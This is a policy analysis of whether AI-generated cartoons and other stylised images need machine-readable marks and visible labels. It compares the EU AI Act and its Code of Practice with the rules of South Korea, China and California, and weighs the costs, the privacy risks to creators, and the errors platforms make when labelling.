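The European Commission explains in paragraphs 90 to 92 of its guidelines that an edit is no longer standard if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Style is also one of the factors in deciding whether an alteration is substantial. The output of a tool that turns photographs into cartoons, or cartoons into photographs, would therefore seem to need a mark.

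The Commission's examples make this less certain, because cartoon conversion is not listed among either the exempt edits or those that need a mark. The closest exempt edits are colouring a black-and-white picture and applying pixel filters to bring out parts of an image. Both change how a picture looks without changing what it shows, and cartoon conversion arguably does the same. Translating a text is also exempt, even though it replaces every word, and turning a photograph into a cartoon is arguably a similar change.

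The edits that need a mark are listed under "semantic changes", and most of them, such as replacing a face, affect what the content shows. The only one that mentions style is rewriting a text so that its "style, structure and meaning" change, which could suggest that changing the style alone does not require a mark.

The broader reading is still better. The Commission says that standard editing does not involve generating new content, but a tool that turns a photograph into a cartoon draws new lines and often new proportions. An alteration can also be substantial if it significantly changes either the input data or their meaning. Cartoon conversion changes most of the data, even if the picture still shows the same people doing the same thing. A simple filter that flattens the colours would probably remain exempt. The Commission expects providers to judge the hard cases between these two individually.

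The duty is clearer when a tool turns a drawing into a photograph. The tool has to generate skin, fabric and light that were not in the drawing, and the result may look like a record of something that never happened. The Commission's list of outputs that need a mark includes realistic video of events that did not occur.

If an app offers both cropping and cartoon conversion, only the converted pictures need marks. Film, animation, game and advertising studios don't need to mark material that stays inside their production process, as long as the final output is marked. An unmarked drawing could leak from a studio, but this is a much smaller gap than an exemption for every cartoon would create.

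On this reading, restyling can remove the duty to add a visible label but not the duty to add a mark. The Commission's historical cartoon, for instance, needs no label, but the tool that generated it should still mark it. The mark may not show whether an image was made from a genuine photograph, because providers do not have to record a file's full history.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice generally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). These marks should withstand typical processing, such as screenshots, as well as deliberate removal, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also forbid tampering in their terms of use. The firm thinks it could be hard to say who is liable if someone removes a robust mark anyway and spreads the unmarked deep fake.

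### Deceivers who use unmarked tools

One objection is that people determined to deceive will use tools that add no marks. The Code leaves some room for this. As Slaughter and May explain, its marking commitments apply to providers of complete AI systems, while firms that release only the underlying models can choose whether to follow the Code. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer may therefore get unmarked pictures.

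The objection is right about these people, and no rule about style will do much to stop them. But they have little use for a style exemption, because they can post a realistic fake without a label and don't need to make a cartoon first. There seems to be no good measure of how much misleading content comes from tools that don't mark their output, so it is hard to know how much of the problem marks could address.

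Many people who make AI pictures, however, are not determined to deceive. The X user who took credit for the fake Maduro photograph and Eliot Higgins, who made the pictures of Trump's arrest, were both open about using AI. People like this are unlikely to look for a tool that leaves out the mark, and few would bother to turn one on if it were optional, so the provider's default determines whether their pictures are marked. If providers exempted stylised output, these users' cartoons would have no mark, even though the users never asked to omit it.

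## Marking everything and labelling only some of it

Most AI pictures are marked only if the provider marks them by default, so lawmakers can require providers to put a machine-readable mark in everything their systems generate, whatever its style. Someone who knows more about the context can then decide separately whether viewers should also see a label. The EU, South Korea, China and California have each adopted some version of this approach, while India requires neither a mark nor a label on content that doesn't look real.

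The four versions differ a good deal, as the table shows by applying each to an AI cartoon of a minister taking a bribe and to a photorealistic picture of the same scene.

| | Mark on the cartoon | Visible label on the cartoon | Visible label on the photorealistic picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Provider must add one | Probably none | Professional deployer must add one |
| **South Korea** | Provider must add a mark or a visible label | Only if the provider prefers it to a mark | Provider must add one |
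| **China** | Provider must add one | User and platform must add one on publication; provider sometimes must | Provider, user and platform must add one |
| **California** | Large provider must add one | User's choice | User's choice |

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text, whatever their style. According to the European Commission's guidelines, its purpose is to let people distinguish AI-generated content from other content and check where it came from. That purpose applies to cartoons as much as to fake photographs. Providers must also make a detector available, because the Act requires marks that people outside the firm can read.

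The Commission accepts that the burden of marking can outweigh its benefit. A car's navigation system needs only simple metadata, provided that its output cannot leave the car. Strictly technical material for a few professionals inside a company may need no mark at all. Game scenes that a system generates live and nobody records may also go unmarked, if marking isn't feasible and players know that AI is generating them. In all these exceptions, the output stays where it was generated. The cartoon would not qualify, however unrealistic it looked, because anyone could download it and pass it on.

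The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Providers do not have to mark files that their systems generated before August, so for years to come a picture may lack a mark only because it is old.

Firms that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must put both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark in images, audio and video. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) points out that only C2PA's meets the Code's criteria. Signatories must also offer a free detector to anyone who might come across the content. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal to each file that shows which detector to use.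 Otherwise a fact-checker with an unfamiliar picture would have to try every firm's detector in turn.

The Code is voluntary, but firms that don't sign it must show regulators in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Code also encourages providers to offer a button that lets users add a visible label when they generate a picture.

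### South Korea's choice between a mark and a label

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that a notice in the interface is enough while AI output stays inside a service. Once a user can download or share the output, the provider must mark the file itself as AI-generated. The provider can add a notice that people can see or hear, or use a machine-readable mark and tell the user about it at least once.

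Output that is hard to distinguish from reality must carry a notice that people can perceive, as well as a machine-readable mark. In a lifelike video, the notice must be perceptible throughout, such as a logo in the corner. For artistic or creative works, the provider can present the notice in a way that doesn't spoil the viewing. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reports that the government has suspended investigations and fines for at least a year, so none are likely before late January 2027.

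This is weaker than a duty to mark everything. A provider can comply by stamping a logo on the cartoon, and anyone who then crops out the logo leaves no trace of AI in the file. The same is true of a lifelike fake, because only the visible notice is compulsory. Shin & Kim add that there is currently no legal basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business for removing a mark.

The law has little effect on readers of webtoons, the scrolling comics that South Koreans read on their phones. An artist who draws panels with an AI tool would probably count as a user, like the YouTuber in Shin & Kim's example who makes videos with Sora, and users have no labelling duty. The firm behind the tool does have one, but a drawn panel is easy to distinguish from reality, so metadata and a single notice at download would be enough. That notice goes to the artist, so readers may never learn that AI was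 involved.

An animation studio is in much the same position, since Shin & Kim treat a film company that adds AI effects to a film as a user too. The artistic exception matters mainly for lifelike work, because animation seldom falls under the stricter rule. A webtoon platform would have duties of its own if it let readers chat with an AI version of a character or generate their own panels, because it would then be offering an AI service.

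### How much of China's confusion test survives

Summaries of China's rules differ on which content needs a visible label. Inside Privacy (2025) says visible labels are compulsory for content that could mislead or confuse the public, while Mondaq's *China requires labelling of contents generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) says the rules cover "any content" that AI generates. The text of the rules shows that each is right about a different stage.

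The confusion test comes from China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 16 requires providers to put an unobtrusive mark in all output. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label only from certain services "which might cause confusion or mislead the public", such as those that imitate voices or generate faces. Other services only have to give users a way to add a label.

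China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, keep this limit for providers. Article 4 requires them to add visible labels when their services fall under the first paragraph of Article 17, which contains the confusion test. Article 5 requires hidden metadata in all generated files and encourages watermarks.

Articles 6 and 10, however, contain no confusion test. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and label it. Platforms must check each file's metadata and add a conspicuous label if the metadata shows that AI made the content. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI was involved, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If both are missing but the platform detects traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated.

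A cartoon can therefore leave an image generator without a visible label but must get one when somebody posts it. China now has universal labelling for anything people publish online, so the old limit matters mostly for pictures that people keep to themselves or share privately. It may matter little even for those, because Article 17, at least in the unofficial English translation, applies the test to services and not to individual pictures. A generator that can produce lifelike faces might have to label its cartoons too.

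Article 9 allows users to ask for a copy without a visible label. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling it, then keep a record for at least six months. The hidden metadata stays in the file. Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) reports that Dreamina, an image and video generator owned by ByteDance, gives copies without a visible label only to paying customers.

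### California's optional label

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's duty. It applies to generative AI services that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than one million monthly visitors or users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Its duties cover images, video and audio but not text. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* adds that the Act exempts services that offer only games, television, films or similar material that users did not make.

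The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in their output and offer a free detector. They must also give users the option of adding a visible label, which must be very hard to remove where that is technically feasible. Because the Act doesn't require a visible label on any picture, however deceptive, someone faking an arrest will leave it off.

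From 1 January 2027, *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large platforms to check content for provenance data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and similar devices must let people put a hidden disclosure in what they record.

The Act may also change. TechInformed wrote after it took effect that lawmakers were still considering changes. Enterprise DNA (2026), a business website, reported that, as of June, a pending bill, SB 1000, would remove both the one-million-user threshold and the visible-label requirement. California would then have a broad marking rule and no rule on visible labels for AI output.

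### What marking costs providers

For any provider that generates both photorealistic pictures and cartoons, marking everything is probably cheaper than exempting some styles. Most of the cost of marking comes from building the system. The provider has to choose a watermark, protect the keys that sign its metadata and run a public detector. Once it has done this for photorealistic pictures, marking cartoons as well should cost very little. A style exemption would save that small amount, but the provider would then need software to decide which pictures qualified, and it would be liable for any mistakes.

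The main exception is a firm that generates only stylised content, such as an app that turns pets into cartoon characters. A style exemption would spare it the whole expense, but there are other ways to help small firms. Under the EU's Code, they can rely on marks that their model supplier adds, share a detector with others and, if they have fewer than a million monthly users, charge very heavy users of the detector. California exempts firms below its threshold, though even a small tool can produce a convincing fake.

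Providers also save money when different places have similar rules. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the three academics who led work on the Code's marking section saying that the EU's rules are aligned with California's. A provider that had to mark everything in one place and only realistic output in another would lose some of those savings.

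Visible labels are inexpensive for providers under either rule. Platforms spend more because they have to settle doubtful cases and deal with complaints. Under a tiered rule, people dispute whether a picture looks real, while a universal rule leads to disputes about whether AI made it, which may be harder to settle if the file has no mark.

### The burden on creators

An imperceptible mark doesn't change how a cartoon looks, but it can threaten the cartoonist's privacy. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, criticised the Code's second draft for not addressing privacy in its section on signed metadata. It argued that people disagree about what counts as personal data in such metadata, so firms would handle it inconsistently. The final Code encourages firms to leave privacy-sensitive details out of the fuller records they may add. The Commission's guidelines say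 that firms should not process information about the creator in order to mark the content.

In China, the hidden metadata includes the provider's name and a reference number for the content. The 2022 rules also require providers to verify their users' real identities and keep logs. Together, these could let the authorities trace an anonymous cartoon of an official to the person who made it. This is a better argument for leaving drawings unmarked than any concern about clutter, since political cartoonists have more to fear from being identified than most people. But satirists who make photorealistic images face the same danger, and a style exemption wouldn't protect them. Keeping personal details and traceable numbers out of the mark would protect both groups.

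Visible labels put a more obvious burden on creators because audiences may think less of labelled work. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) reports that when Meta began putting "Made with AI" on pictures that year, people who had used an AI tool for small edits, such as extending a background, objected that the label on their work was punitive. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested that it would take the amount of AI editing into account.

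In China, platforms also put AI labels on work by people who don't use AI. Oxford China Policy Lab reports that digital artists constantly struggle with notices that their work "may contain AI", and that some now livestream themselves drawing to prove otherwise. A universal rule makes these mistakes more likely because platforms have to look for AI in drawings as well as in images that look like photographs. Under a tiered rule, they have no reason to question an obvious drawing.

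Even a low error rate would affect many people. Rednote, a Chinese social media platform, receives over nine million posts a day. If eight million were made without AI and its software wrongly flagged 1% of them, 80,000 posts a day would get a false label. A platform could avoid most of these mistakes by labelling content only when it found a mark or the user declared AI use, but it would then miss any AI content whose mark someone had removed.

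### Mistakes that platforms can and cannot correct

Classification errors do more damage at the marking stage than at the labelling stage. A platform that mistakes a lifelike picture for a drawing can still add a label when somebody complains, but a provider has no practical way to mark a file that has already left its system. It therefore makes sense to leave any sorting until a platform displays the content.

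Universal marks also make tiered labels easier to apply. Without them, platforms depend on unreliable detection software, which does especially badly on real photographs edited with AI. Oxford China Policy Lab cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but only 55% when AI had changed part of an authentic one. If a mark survives, the platform knows AI was involved and only has to judge how the picture looks.

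Investigators benefit most from the hidden marks, because visible labels are easy to forge or crop out. Signatories to the EU's Code must let people who check a file download a signed result that identifies the file and the time of the check, so that an editor or a court can confirm it later.

### No one has to judge what deceives

The best argument for universal visible labels is that a platform only has to know how content was made, rather than predict whether viewers will be deceived by it. Even experienced researchers with a detailed codebook often disagreed about which posts were deep fakes under EU law. Under a universal rule, a platform's software can read the mark and display the label without anyone having to decide whether a joke about a minister is misleading.

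Basing rules on how media was made also keeps political judgements away from companies that many people distrust. Leibowicz suggests that policymakers often focus on technique because judging what content means would give a few social media platforms more control. A government could also abuse a deception test to discredit a critic's video more easily than it could abuse a rule that applied equally to its own AI videos.

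However, people still have to decide how much AI use counts, as Meta found, and measuring how much AI changed doesn't settle that. Leibowicz considers a fake of Joe Biden cursing, which circulated in July 2024 with a false PBS label. If AI had generated only one word of a real speech, an obscenity, the clip could still badly misrepresent him. Using AI to extend the sky in a holiday photo changes far more of the content but misleads hardly anyone.

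The argument is also much stronger against a deception test than against a style exemption, because a platform can exempt images that are clearly drawings without judging what they mean.

### A label that keeps its meaning

Supporters of tiered labels reply that a label should tell viewers something they need to know. If viewers see it on every cartoon fox, they may ignore it on a fake video of an arrest. The European Commission has a similar concern about chatbot notices and advises providers to adapt them to their context so that users don't develop "banner blindness".

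Fewer labels would also do less harm to truthful content. In March 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, and the US standards agency NIST held a workshop where companies discussed their own user research. According to Leibowicz, who works for Partnership on AI, some participants said that most labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. Under a style exemption, an accurate news story with an AI illustration in watercolour would avoid this distrust because it would need no label, but one with a photorealistic AI illustration would not.

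However, nobody yet knows how quickly people tire of AI labels, and platforms don't have to use the same label for everything. They could put a small, neutral notice on every AI picture and a prominent one on those that look real. Viewers who want to support human artists could then tell which pictures are AI-made, and people would still pay attention to the prominent label. The EU's icons don't offer this choice, because they distinguish AI-generated content from AI-modified content, regardless of how realistic it looks.

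Using two labels is a reasonable compromise, but it gives up the main advantage of a universal rule because the platform has to sort pictures by appearance again. Its value also depends on where the small notice goes. If the notice sits next to the picture, it adds to the clutter that tiered labelling is meant to avoid. If viewers have to open a menu to find it, it duplicates what the platform could provide on request by reading the mark. For drawings, information on request is probably enough to prevent deception, but it does less for people who want to avoid AI art as they browse.

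### Marks that nobody reads

A hidden mark helps viewers only if someone reads it and tells them the result. EU law requires information about AI content to reach people by the time they are first exposed to it. For marks, the Commission interprets first exposure as the moment when someone wants to check the content and opens a detector, which people who believe a fake photograph have no reason to do.

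Platforms could check for marks on people's behalf, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks and make them identifiable. The Code is no stricter for signatories that run their own platforms, such as Google and Meta. The Digital Services Act gives very large platforms a reason to read marks, but it doesn't require them to display what they find.

China has such a rule, but its experience suggests that the rule alone is not enough. In early June 2026, nine months after the Measures took effect and during another enforcement campaign, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. One likely reason is that China requires only metadata, which a screenshot removes. The EU asks for sturdier marks but doesn't require platforms to show them. A system that combined the EU's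 marks with China's requirement that platforms read and show them would probably reach more viewers than either does now.

California's platform rule will be a partial test of this from January. It covers provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA's signed metadata fits that description well, but the rule may leave out watermarks that only the company that developed them can read.

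The objection is a good reason to put duties on platforms, but a poor one for leaving cartoons unmarked. A platform that starts reading marks next year can find them in files that people generate today, if those files carry marks. Lawmakers who want tiered labels could not copy China's rule word for word, however, because it requires a conspicuous label whenever a platform finds a mark. They could instead require platforms to check every file, show the result to anyone who asks, and put a label on the picture itself only when it looks real.
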